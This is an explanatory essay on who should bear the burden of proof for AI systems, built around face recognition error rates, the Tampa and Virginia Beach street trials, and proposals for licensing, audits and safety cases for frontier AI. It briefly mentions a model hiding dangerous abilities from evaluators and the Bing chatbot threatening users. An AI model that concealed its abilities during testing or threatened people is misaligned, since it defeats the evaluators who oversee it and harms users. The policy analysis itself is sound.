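# Who must prove that an AI system works or does harm: lessons from face recognition purchases, tests and bans

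## What face recognition tests measure and what a burden of proof is

Face recognition uses software to work out whose face is in an image by comparing it with stored images of known people. Research began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the company Panoramic Research marked facial landmarks on photographs by hand and used a computer to compare them. People now use the technology to unlock phones, airlines use it to board passengers, and police use it to look for suspects.

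In 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, pointed face recognition cameras at a public street, and several American airports soon began installing similar systems. Nobody had to show first that the technology worked. Vendors, government testers, civil-liberties groups, courts and city councils have argued since then about who must provide what evidence to whom. Lawyers would call this an argument about the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce enough evidence for a claim or lose the decision. People are now having the same argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the argument about face recognition concerns a few numbers that are easy to misread.

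### From a face to an alarm

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in the picture and may rotate, centre and resize it. A feature extractor then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called the template. Early systems built this list from distances such as the width of the mouth. Over the decade after 2014, most vendors switched to neural networks. They train these on large collections of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people do not. Finally, a comparator takes two templates and returns a single number, the similarity score.

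Each developer uses its own scale for the score, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or even 0 to 19,000, and no standard defines what the values mean. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. A low score is also ambiguous, because a blurred picture of the right person can score as low as a sharp picture of a stranger.

The threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. The system's owner sets it, often on the vendor's recommendation, so two agencies can run identical software and get very different results.

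How the system uses the scores depends on its task. In verification, the software compares a live face with one stored image to check a claimed identity. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, put the question as "Is this the same person or not?" In identification, the software compares one face with many stored images and looks for any match. A watchlist is the set of stored photographs that an identification system compares with passing faces.

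Identification is the much harder task. In the month of the September 11 attacks, the security specialist Schneier (2001) thought that biometrics (recognition by bodily features) would work well for checking airport employees but poorly for picking terrorists out of crowds. An employer can take a clear photograph of each new pilot or mechanic and knows whose face it is. The only available picture of a terrorist might be grainy and taken years earlier from far away.

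The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A passer-by compared with 1,000 watchlist photographs then has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm, rising to about one in a hundred with 10,000 photographs. These figures treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. The owner can raise the threshold to compensate. According to the National Academies, a small rise is usually enough, because the highest score among strangers grows slowly as the list gets longer. It is not enough for identical twins, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart.

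### Two error rates and one threshold

A watchlist system's false alarm rate, which technical documents usually call the false positive identification rate, is the share of faces not on the watchlist that the system wrongly reports as matches. Its miss rate, usually called the false negative identification rate, is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system fails to report. For verification, testers calculate a false match rate and a false non-match rate over single comparisons. A false match rate can look much smaller than a false alarm rate simply because it doesn't account for the length of the watchlist.

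Misses and false matches affect different people, depending on how the system is used. Grother and colleagues give the example of a system used to find previously deported people among arriving travellers. A miss is a security problem for the government, while a false match flags a legitimate visitor. At a locked door, a miss inconveniences an employee, who can try again, while the building's owner bears the risk of a false match that lets an intruder in.

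No threshold eliminates both false matches and missed matches. Pairs of photographs of the same person mostly score high and pairs of strangers mostly score low, but the two ranges overlap. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more people who are on the watchlist, and lowering it does the reverse.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how the threshold affects errors in the software that searches the UK's Police National Database, using about 180,000 stored images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the stored set, a miss rate of 0.09%. A threshold of 0.9 raised the miss rate to 8.1%, but none of the 3,914 searches for people outside the set produced a false alarm. At 0.8 false alarms reappeared, at rates of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects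 and 0.04% for white subjects, a difference that an average over all subjects would have hidden.

Patrick Grother of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main tests of face recognition products, says no single percentage can state an algorithm's accuracy (Route Fifty, *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018). Testers plot the two error rates, false alarms and misses, against each other across all thresholds. A vendor who quotes only two figures may have picked them from different points on that curve. *Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001), an account of the US government's first test of commercial products, warned that a quoted false alarm rate and miss rate do not necessarily belong together.

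The photographs matter as much as the threshold. According to the National Academies, the best algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots. Those pictures were mostly posed and well lit, and accuracy falls sharply without such conditions. The figure also covers only searches for people who were in the database, so it doesn't measure how often the software would flag someone who wasn't. Testers distinguish technology tests, which use stored images, from scenario tests of a whole system in a staged setting and operational tests at the real site, because a result from the first kind doesn't establish how the system will perform in the other two.

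Some police searches use no threshold. A detective who submits a picture of an unknown suspect typically gets back a fixed number of the most similar stored faces, say 50, and looks through them. The software returns 50 candidates even if the suspect is not on file, so its false alarm rate is 100% by design. Whether the police end up with the wrong person then depends heavily on the human reviewer, and a test of the algorithm alone does not measure how well the reviewer does.

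### How many alarms are right

A guard who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that this person really is on the watchlist. Neither error rate gives the answer. It also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If N people pass the camera and W of them are on the watchlist, then with a miss rate M and a false alarm rate F:

share of alarms that are right = W × (1 − M) ÷ [W × (1 − M) + (N − W) × F]

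The share of alarms that are correct is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, correct and false. In an invented example, 10,000 people pass a face recognition camera, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system catches 80% of those 10, which makes 8 correct alarms. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so the other 9,990 people set off about 10 false alarms. About 8 of the 18 alarms are therefore correct, or 44%.

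The same system, with the same two error rates, gives quite different results in other crowds:

| People on the watchlist among 10,000 passers-by | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 10.0 | 44% |
| 100 | 80 | 9.9 | 89% |

Moving the threshold also changes the share of alarms that are right. Suppose a lower threshold lets the system catch 9 of the 10 wanted people but raises the false alarm rate to 1%. The guards then get about 100 false alarms, and only 8% of all alarms are right.

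Schneier imagined a more extreme case, in which software is right 99.99% of the time about terrorists and non-terrorists alike, and one flyer in ten million is a terrorist. The software would raise 1,000 false alarms for every real terrorist, and Schneier expected that staff would soon stop trusting it. The same effect occurs outside terrorism and watchlists. A handout from the National Academies describes a dormitory door that wrongly refuses one resident in a thousand. Every refusal is a mistake if no outsider ever tries to get in, but about half are correct if one attempt in a thousand comes from an outsider, even though the door's error rate is the same.

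A system can be acceptable even if few of its alarms are correct. Ten false alarms a day do little harm if a guard quickly compares two photographs and lets the person through, but great harm if each one leads to an arrest. But a buyer who knows only the two error rates cannot tell what share of alarms will be correct, and a vendor cannot honestly promise a figure without estimating how many wanted people will pass the cameras.

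### The four parts of a burden of proof

A burden of proof is easier to work with as four separate questions: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it, and what happens until they decide. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce the evidence and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a judge or jury decides whether it has done so, and the law presumes the accused innocent until then.

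For the invented watchlist system, the first question is open. The vendor knows the product best, the police know the site, and critics may be the only people with a motive to look for faults. Grother and colleagues place part of the duty on the system's owner, who they think must know how the algorithm performs, preferably from measurements on the owner's own images.

The second question is about the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the duty is met. Suppose a vendor claims a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and testers send 100 strangers past the camera without a single alarm. A system with a rate of 1%, ten times the claim, would pass the same test more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 strangers in a row with no alarm. The National Physical Laboratory's 3,914 searches without a false alarm seem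 to be enough. However, the photographs came from only 401 people, and several pictures of one person are weaker evidence than pictures of several people.

Who judges the evidence can matter more than how much of it there is. A police department that has already announced a purchase, a laboratory paid by the vendor and a city council facing an election may interpret the same results differently. Anyone judging a face recognition test needs at least the rates of false matches and missed matches, the match threshold at which they were measured and a description of the images.

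The last question is what is allowed by default, while nothing has been shown either way. Tests take months and sometimes settle nothing, so the default can decide the matter in practice. Delay favours the police and the vendor if the police may use the system until someone proves that it fails, but it favours the critics if the police must wait for proof that it works. While they wait, the public goes without any benefit the system would have brought.

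### Proof that a system works and proof that it harms

These four questions need separate answers for the claim that the system does its job and the claim that it hurts people. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed face recognition in airports, it held that the software's effectiveness needed careful examination before questions about privacy could be considered (ACLU, 2001). This reasoning is appealing because there is no point in weighing a loss of privacy against a security gain that does not exist.

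In *Drawing a Blank*, the ACLU's report on Tampa, Stanley and Steinhardt (2002) turned this into a rule about who must show what. They argued that because camera surveillance carries social costs, its proponents "must at least demonstrate" that it will be highly effective. They wanted evidence of the benefit but largely assumed the cost. Someone who doubts the cost could fairly ask the critics to prove it, and Stanley and Steinhardt had less evidence for that. They had police logs showing no correct identifications, but they stated that they had no evidence of misuse by the Tampa police. Their examples of abuse came from elsewhere, such as officers in Michigan who had used a police database to stalk women.

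The two claims also call for different evidence. Error rates provide much of the evidence about whether a system works. They are also relevant to harm, because a false alarm can lead to a false accusation or a detention, but they do not measure the harm a system does when it works as intended. For example, software that never made a mistake would be better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong. Test scores therefore cannot show that a system is harmless or that it has hurt anyone.

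### Timeline

The US Department of Defense began its face recognition programme, FERET, in 1993 and tested algorithms in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996. The government first tested commercial products in May and June 2000, and Blackburn and colleagues published the results in February 2001. Tampa's police began scanning faces on 29 June 2001 and suspended the system on 11 August, a month before the September 11 attacks. The ACLU published its report on the police logs in January 2002. In 2003 NIST reported that algorithms recognised women and young people less well than men and older people. Neural networks transformed the field from 2014, and in December 2019 Grother and colleagues published error rates by demographic group for 189 algorithms. In 2023 NIST split its vendor test into separate programmes for recognition and for other face analysis, such as age estimation. On 26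 December 2025 a federal rule took effect that extended face recognition to all noncitizens entering or leaving the United States. By May 2026 at least 18 states had considered laws on police use within the previous five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

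## Choosing who must show what

People disagree over who must produce the evidence about a new technology. Some say whoever sells or uses the system should have to, and some say whoever objects to it should. Others want a neutral tester to produce the evidence and a public body to decide.

### Proof from the seller or user

Stanley and Steinhardt demanded that supporters of face recognition show it was effective at "the goal for which it is being justified", which in Tampa was catching terrorists and other criminals. Good results at an easier task would not have been enough. They also refused to accept deterrence as a substitute. Cameras that catch nobody might still scare criminals away, but only while the public wrongly believes the cameras work, and Stanley and Steinhardt thought the police should not depend on hiding the truth about their tools.

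The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale later extended this demand from cameras to AI in general. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they observed that policymakers tend to presume that a company's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They proposed the reverse, "unlawfulness by default". In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they developed this proposal more fully. An agency would license a high-risk system only after the provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. High-risk systems would include those for biometric identification and law enforcement. The agency could start with the largest companies' most troubling practices and fund its work with licence fees.

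Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing because remedies after harm has occurred are often late or weak. Lawsuits take years, large companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and money cannot make up for some injuries. They would keep lawsuits and audits alongside licensing.

Similarly, a bill in the Hawaii legislature would require people who want to introduce an AI innovation to show that it does no harm. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* objected that this was a sure way to kill any new technology.

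### Proof from the objector

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours light regulation, has made the fullest case for the opposite default. He calls it permissionless innovation, meaning that people may try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm. He said in Meyer's interview *Entrepreneurs Should Be Innocent Until Proven Guilty* that innovators should have the same presumption of innocence as a defendant.

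Thierer (2022) argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that critics must prove a system is risky, not just suggest that it might be. Their analysis must also count what people would lose if a rule kept the product from them. Those losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an unbuilt product would have helped. Thierer also argues that engineers learn mostly from failures in use, so a rule that forbids trials keeps them from learning how to make the product safer. Rules written in advance can also miss harms that nobody foresaw. He would rely instead on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

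Thierer makes exceptions for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He thinks autonomous weapons qualify and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already qualify, so his argument does not clearly support unrestricted face recognition by the police. But he does not accept every warning of catastrophe. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman opposed a US bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

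Some proposals set a minimum size for the harm. The AI company Anthropic drafted a bill that would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under such a rule, release remains the default for models that threaten only smaller harms, however likely those harms are.

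### Evidence from a neutral tester

Sellers and objectors both have a stake in the result. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises AI companies' safety policies for letting a developer with such a stake pick the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. The developer therefore decides which risks everyone else must tolerate.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define levels of hazard and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would then check the safeguards from inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* likewise calls for audits by certified outside groups and supports a draft bill by two members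 of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would require third-party audits of frontier AI.

A public body can also do this job badly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the US government began in effect to license AI models under a framework that it had not published, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Developers cannot reliably meet an unpublished standard, and critics cannot contest it.

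A law that requires independent tests still needs a default for inconclusive results, so it has to assign the burden of proof even if the tester is perfectly neutral.

### Information, mistakes and delay

Sellers usually know most about their products, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals to put the burden of proof on AI providers. Some of these proposals call for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden also affects what a company tries to find out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company therefore has a reason not to look for harm if objectors must prove it. Requiring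 the company to prove safety makes it look, but also gives it a reason to publish only the favourable results.

After the sale, the user often learns things the seller doesn't know. A police force, for example, sees its own camera angles and crowds, and what its officers do after an alarm. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with the certification of aircraft, argues that whoever deploys a system should have to keep showing that its approval is valid. Current practice with AI is to assume the approval is valid until something goes wrong.

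It is more reasonable to ask objectors for proof when mistakes are easy to undo. A city can switch off its cameras, but it cannot undo a night that someone spent in a cell. Switching a system off also gets harder once people depend on it. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of Italy's data protection authority, which in 2023 prohibited ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika after many people had begun to use them. The authority had to choose between leaving unlawful systems in use and distressing their users. Thierer described the same dependence to Meyer as an advantage for innovators. He said that companies such as Uber and Airbnb grew quickly without permission and so built up "an army of citizen-lobbyists" to defend them. If both accounts are right, a government that lets a product spread may be unable to stop it later.

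Delay helps sellers who are allowed to sell while the argument continues. Under a licensing rule, it also helps companies that already have approved products, because a slow regulator keeps their competitors out. A fixed deadline for the decision would limit both advantages.

The seller's burden can also be impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that a system will never harm anyone. Malgieri and Pasquale come close to asking for such proof when they write that developers must demonstrate that their technology is not discriminatory, manipulative or unfair. Testers can establish narrower claims, for example that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% in stated conditions.

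Objectors have a similar problem when they warn of disasters that have not happened yet. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are weak evidence of safety. If the flights are treated as independent trials, they rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

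### How strong the proof must be

The standard of proof should depend on the stakes. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a system is acceptable. Let B be the benefit of approving it if it is acceptable and H the harm of approving it if it is not. If refusal counts as zero, the expected value of approval is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

Approval pays when this is at least zero, which means when

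p ≥ H ÷ (H + B)

| Harm as a multiple of the benefit | Lowest probability at which approval pays |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Whether the seller or the objector needs more evidence depends on how likely the product is to be acceptable before it is tested, and on how the harm from an unacceptable product compares with the benefit from an acceptable one. Suppose 70% of comparable products have turned out to be acceptable. If the harm and benefit are equal, a buyer can approve the next product untested, and an objector needs evidence to bring the probability below 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the seller needs evidence to raise the probability from 70% to 90%. By Bayes' rule, this takes a test result about four times as likely from an acceptable product as from an unacceptable one.

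Much of the dispute over AI is therefore about the size of H compared with B. Thierer thinks that most AI failures will be mundane, which makes H small. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a forum post about large language models, weighs a worst outcome of permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity against the benefit of getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. With those stakes, p must be very close to 100%.

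The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Shopkeepers may benefit from street cameras while a passer-by whom the police wrongly detain bears the harm. The same groups may also bear the harm every time, as the unequal false alarm rates of the UK police software suggest. Strict liability is one way to shift the loss, by making a company pay for the harm its product does even if it was not careless. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the idea is gaining support for AI, but that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Liability also does not help if the harm is greater than the company can pay.

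The formula also omits the option of testing first. If a working system brings a benefit of 1, a bad one does harm of 9, and the probability that the system works is 95%, immediate approval has an expected value of 0.5, so the formula supports it. But a perfect test would raise the expected value to 0.85, even after subtracting 0.1 for its expense and the delay, because the buyer would never approve a bad system. Real tests are less reliable, so the gain is smaller.

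A limited trial can also lower the required probability. If the harm builds up steadily and a city would notice it and stop after a tenth of the planned period, H falls from 9 to 0.9 and the required probability falls from 90% to 47%. This supports Thierer's preference for trial and error, but only where someone is watching for the harm and it builds up gradually. People who hold that no accuracy result could justify face recognition would reject the whole calculation, because they deny that any benefit can offset the harm.

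### Would a duty to prove safety ban AI?

*Shifting the burden of proof* objects that people who test AI models tend to assume a model is safe if outside evaluators find no danger. Besides citing the stakes, the post argues that tests may miss dangerous abilities, especially if a model hides them, and that the evaluators have less money, expertise and access than the developers. It proposes a system like US drug regulation, in which companies run the trials and wait for the government to review the evidence.

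One commenter replied that the most obvious reading of this was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like and so no developer could supply one. The commenter expected looser requirements to do little for safety. Developers might have to submit a six-thousand-page document, which only large companies could afford to produce, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. A defender of the post answered that a duty to show safety beyond reasonable doubt was quite different from a ban.

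The commenter is right about a literal reading. The post says researchers have no concrete answer yet about what evidence would be enough, and it calls for caution until they do. One standard it suggests is a full or nearly full understanding of how a model makes decisions. The rule is a ban for as long as developers cannot meet that standard. But the objection applies to the standard of proof and doesn't show that the burden belongs with the evaluators. A developer could bear the burden under a standard of 90% probability, if someone could estimate it. Another commenter suggested "burden of evidence" as a better phrase, since in practice a company would report how hard it had searched for problems and what it had found. A regulator would still have to decide how much searching is enough.

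Other replies concerned the harm done by refusing approval, which the formula sets at zero. One commenter complained that the US drug regulator had kept safe and effective medicines from patients and suggested aviation as a better model. Another thought AI was more like medicine, because too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, while a delayed drug can lead to deaths. A further worry was that strict rules would stop a responsible developer and let a less responsible one build the technology first. If refusal can do harm, the probability needed for approval falls.

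### Evidence before rules

The same argument arises over whether legislators must prove a danger before they regulate it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

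Casper and colleagues answer that such demands can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for or taken money from the industry. Casper and colleagues also note that in 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that in 1990 Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action.

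Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because duties to register models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents produce the missing evidence. In face recognition, for example, the ACLU used Florida's open-records law to get the Tampa police logs.

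The best answer to them is that process rules also have drawbacks and also require knowledge. The early warnings about tobacco and climate change were right, but legislators cannot know in advance which warnings will be. Thierer mentions the camera, which people first dreaded and soon accepted. Mistaken rules also tend to stay in force. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. And a law that requires a safety test must specify what to test for. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, called it premature to legally require developers to take particular precautions if tests find particular abilities, because researchers did not know enough about which abilities to look for or how to measure them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification"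 more often than not.

This answer is a strong objection to laws that prescribe particular tests, but a much weaker one to a duty to keep records or report incidents, which would be useful whichever danger turns out to be real. Bommasani and colleagues themselves called for a registry and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in either. The disagreement with Thierer is more fundamental. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium for AI* (Thierer, 2025) proposed to Congress a "learning period" free of premature AI regulation. If such a moratorium also covered reporting duties, legislators would have to learn mainly from what companies chose to publish.

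## Writing down the claim before a purchase

Nobody can prove that a system works until someone has written down what "works" means. The Tampa police tried face recognition twice in 2001 without writing this down, and both times a supplier provided the system for free.

### Nineteen matches at the Super Bowl

On 28 January 2001, hidden cameras scanned the faces of about 100,000 people attending the Super Bowl at Raymond James Stadium in Tampa. Software compared the faces with the files of local police, state agencies and the FBI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals*, Graphco Technologies had approached the police and offered a free tryout. Nobody told the crowd, so people who objected had no chance to stay out, as The Register's *Feds use biometrics against Super Bowl fans* (2001) pointed out.

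The police reported 19 matches and made no arrests. Their spokesman, Joe Durkin, told the Los Angeles Times that the department had used the system for a week to "see if we liked it", and that the department did like it. He said the matches confirmed a suspicion that such a big crowd would attract people trying to take advantage of it, and that the system would have been "priceless" if it had found a terrorist. By this reasoning, no result could have counted against the system.

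Accounts differ on who the 19 people were. The Tampa authorities said at the time that they had criminal histories, none of them "significant". Fifteen years later Vice wrote that they had outstanding warrants. The earlier account fits the lack of arrests better, because a warrant would have given the police a reason to arrest someone. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Vice describes anyone checking whether the software had identified the 19 correctly.

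Unchecked matches are very weak evidence that a system works. Even if nobody on the watchlist had come to the game, a false alarm rate of 0.019% would have produced 19 matches from 100,000 faces. Nobody knew how many people on the watchlist were in the stadium, so nobody could work out how many the cameras had missed. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (2001) cited electronics experts who thought the low number of matches probably had more to do with the system's reliability than with the crowd's good behaviour.

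Woodward (2001), in *Super Bowl Surveillance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, defended the trial as a prudent step even though it caught no terrorists. He argued that face recognition can deter crime, and cited the London borough of Newham, where crime fell after police installed 300 cameras and added face recognition. He admitted that the criminals might have gone elsewhere. Because Newham added both cameras and face recognition, we also can't tell from the fall in crime what the software contributed.

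### A free trial in Ybor City

Five months after the game, the Tampa police began a longer trial in Ybor City, a nightlife district where they already ran 36 street cameras. Visionics, whose software the US government had tested the year before, added its FaceIt program to the cameras at no charge. *The Tampa “Smart CCTV” Experiment* (Gates, 2010) describes a two-year free trial, while Vice mentions a free year. Both accounts could be right if the police renewed a one-year deal, and Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition* (2003) reports an annual agreement.

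With a free trial, a police department can skip the steps that usually make it say what a system is for. A department that wants money must explain to someone what the money will buy, and companies competing for a contract need a specification to bid on. The engineer who installed the software for Tampa's trial called Ybor City his "living laboratory". The city council did approve the project, but Gates found some indication that several members had not fully understood what they had approved. The trial also wasn't entirely free, because officers had to spend their shifts operating the software.

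Officials added more goals for the cameras. Detective Bill Todd said they would "send a message" that the police cared about the neighbourhood and would help attract visitors. City councilman Bob Buckhorn spoke of finding wanted people, sexual predators and lost children, although Gates found no explicit policy on predators or lost children. The department's written guidelines, which Stanley and Steinhardt obtained for the ACLU, allowed officers to add photographs of wanted people, people with criminal records and anyone who might provide "valuable intelligence".

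These goals need different tests. The system can help catch a fugitive only if it raises a correct alarm and an officer reaches the person in time. It could reassure visitors just by making them believe the cameras work, even if it never recognised a face.

### What the cameras found

Scanning began on 29 June 2001. An operator had to choose each person and zoom in by hand before the software could compare the face with the watchlist. A newspaper reporter who visited in July saw the operator capture 457 faces in a night, while an estimated 125,000 people came to Ybor City on a typical Friday. That is about one visitor in 270, so even flawless software would have missed nearly every wanted person in the district. Todd's estimate of up to 30,000 people would still mean only about one in 66.

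The earliest logs the police released cover 12, 13, 14 and 20 July. On those days the operators recorded 14 alarms, all of them false. In two cases the software had matched a passer-by with a photograph of someone of the opposite sex. Officers dismissed three more because the age, weight or another feature was obviously wrong, and they marked the other nine "not subject".

If the operators captured about 457 faces on each of the four days, the false alarm rate was about 0.8%. At that rate, scanning all 125,000 visitors would have set off nearly a thousand false alarms in one night. False alarms stayed manageable only because the operators zoomed in by hand, which was slow and left most of the crowd unchecked.

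Fourteen alarms are a small sample. A system whose alarms were correct one time in ten would still produce 14 false alarms in a row about 23% of the time. The logs are therefore strong evidence that the system was performing badly, but not proof that it could never have caught anyone.

The log sheets are blank after 20 July. Stanley and Steinhardt reported two possible reasons after speaking to the police. The department may have raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, which would also have increased misses. Or the officers may have decided to record only correct matches, and there were none. A blank sheet could therefore mean that there were no alarms that night, or that there were many false alarms and nobody recorded them.

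The police stopped using the system on 11 August. Todd said the department had redrawn its districts and had to train new officers, and planned to start using the system again later. Stanley and Steinhardt doubted that the police would have left a valuable tool unused for so long just because of redistricting. Their inference is reasonable, but the documents do not establish why the police stopped, and both redistricting and poor performance may have played a part. Gates goes too far in writing that the documents revealed the police had stopped precisely because the system performed poorly.

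The public saw the logs only because of the ACLU's open-records requests. The ACLU sent its first request on 2 August, while the system was still running, and asked among other things how the city had decided to adopt it. It wrote again in October and November. On 4 December, when the system had been off for almost four months, the police handed over the logs, the guidelines, the agreement with Visionics and a training video.

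Soon after the ACLU published its report, Visionics announced an upgrade that would take faces from six video feeds at once. No identifications followed, and the police ended the trial in August 2003. The department had never set a standard that could settle whether the trial had succeeded, and its officers disagreed. Captain Bob Guidara said the system "was of no benefit to us", while Durkin said he "wouldn't consider it a failure", according to Gates. The police chief, Bennie Holder, told reporters that the software had "proved reliable in testing" but had led to no identifications or arrests, Security Sales & Integration reported.

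### Virginia Beach and the word "works"

By September 2003 the resort city of Virginia Beach was the only American city still scanning faces on its streets. It had been more careful than Tampa. According to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*, the city held public forums, put up warning signs and appointed independent auditors who could enter the control room unannounced. Only three officers had the passwords to enter or delete data. A state grant of $150,000 paid for much of the system.

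After a year the cameras had led to no arrests. Control room staff dismissed numerous false alarms and sent officers out only twice. One suspect disappeared into the crowd, and the other was not the felon in the photograph. Deputy police chief Gregory Mullen nevertheless said "the system works", because it could capture images and match them with those in the database.

Kent Willis, who directed the ACLU's Virginia branch, objected that the police "haven't caught anyone, and they still say it works". He asked what it would take for them to realise they were wasting money, according to an ACLU press release. The two men disagreed about what "works" meant, since Mullen meant that the software could perform its function and Willis thought it should produce results. The city's forums, signs and auditors offered some protection against misuse, but none set a level of performance the system had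 to reach.

A count of arrests alone is not a fair test, because perhaps none of the people on the watchlist ever walked past the cameras. The list held about 1,000 images, including those of 650 felons with outstanding warrants. To find out whether the cameras miss people, the police have to add volunteers to the watchlist and send them down the street, much as Boston's airport did in its terminals in 2002.

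### A claim that a buyer could have demanded

Tampa could have asked Visionics to sign a statement like the one below before the first scan. The numbers are examples, and a city with other priorities would choose different ones.

| Part of the claim | What the agreement could have stated |
|---|---|
| Task | Alert officers to adults with outstanding felony warrants |
| Site | The existing Ybor City cameras, on Friday and Saturday nights, in ordinary street lighting |
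| Watchlist | At most 1,000 photographs of people with such warrants, which the police review every month, plus 100 volunteers |
| Limit on misses | The system reports at least 59 of the 100 volunteers, each of whom walks down the street once |
| Limit on false alarms | The system raises no more than 4 false alarms in the first 10,000 faces, at the same threshold |
| Deadline | 90 days after the first scan |
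| Stopping rule | The police switch the system off if it fails either limit, if the logs are incomplete or if the deadline passes without a clear result; only a new council vote can restart it |

If the system reports 59 of the 100 volunteers, the city can be 95% confident that it catches more than half of the wanted people who walk by. A volunteer counts as a miss if the operator never zooms in on them. Tampa's system would almost certainly have failed this test, whether its operators captured one visitor in 270 or one in 66.

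With four false alarms in 10,000 faces, the city could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.1%. At 457 faces a night, reaching 10,000 would take 22 nights, and 90 days include about 26 Friday and Saturday nights. Tampa's operators logged more than three times the permitted number of false alarms in four days.

Woodward had already recommended part of this in May 2001, a month before the scanning in Ybor City began. He said governments should give a reason for holding the information, set clear criteria for the watchlist, remove outdated entries and use the technology openly. Under these rules, the police could not have used a vague category such as "valuable intelligence", or would at least have had to defend it. But he did not propose a limit on errors or a date for stopping.

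Such a contract may be too strict for an experiment. Gates argues that developers can make face recognition work on city streets only by testing it there, with setbacks along the way. Jane Castor, a former Tampa police chief, told Vice that the city had wondered whether the technology had any benefit, "so we tested it out". This is a good reason to allow a trial with looser limits. For example, the police could have asked the system to catch only one volunteer in five. But they would still have had to choose the limit before they saw the results, because otherwise they could have called any outcome a success.

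The claim in the table also does not cover any deterrent effect. To justify the cameras as a deterrent, Tampa needed a separate claim, such as that crime would fall by a stated amount compared with a similar district that had ordinary cameras. Gates notes that crime in Ybor City did not drop significantly during the trial.

### Mobile Fortify

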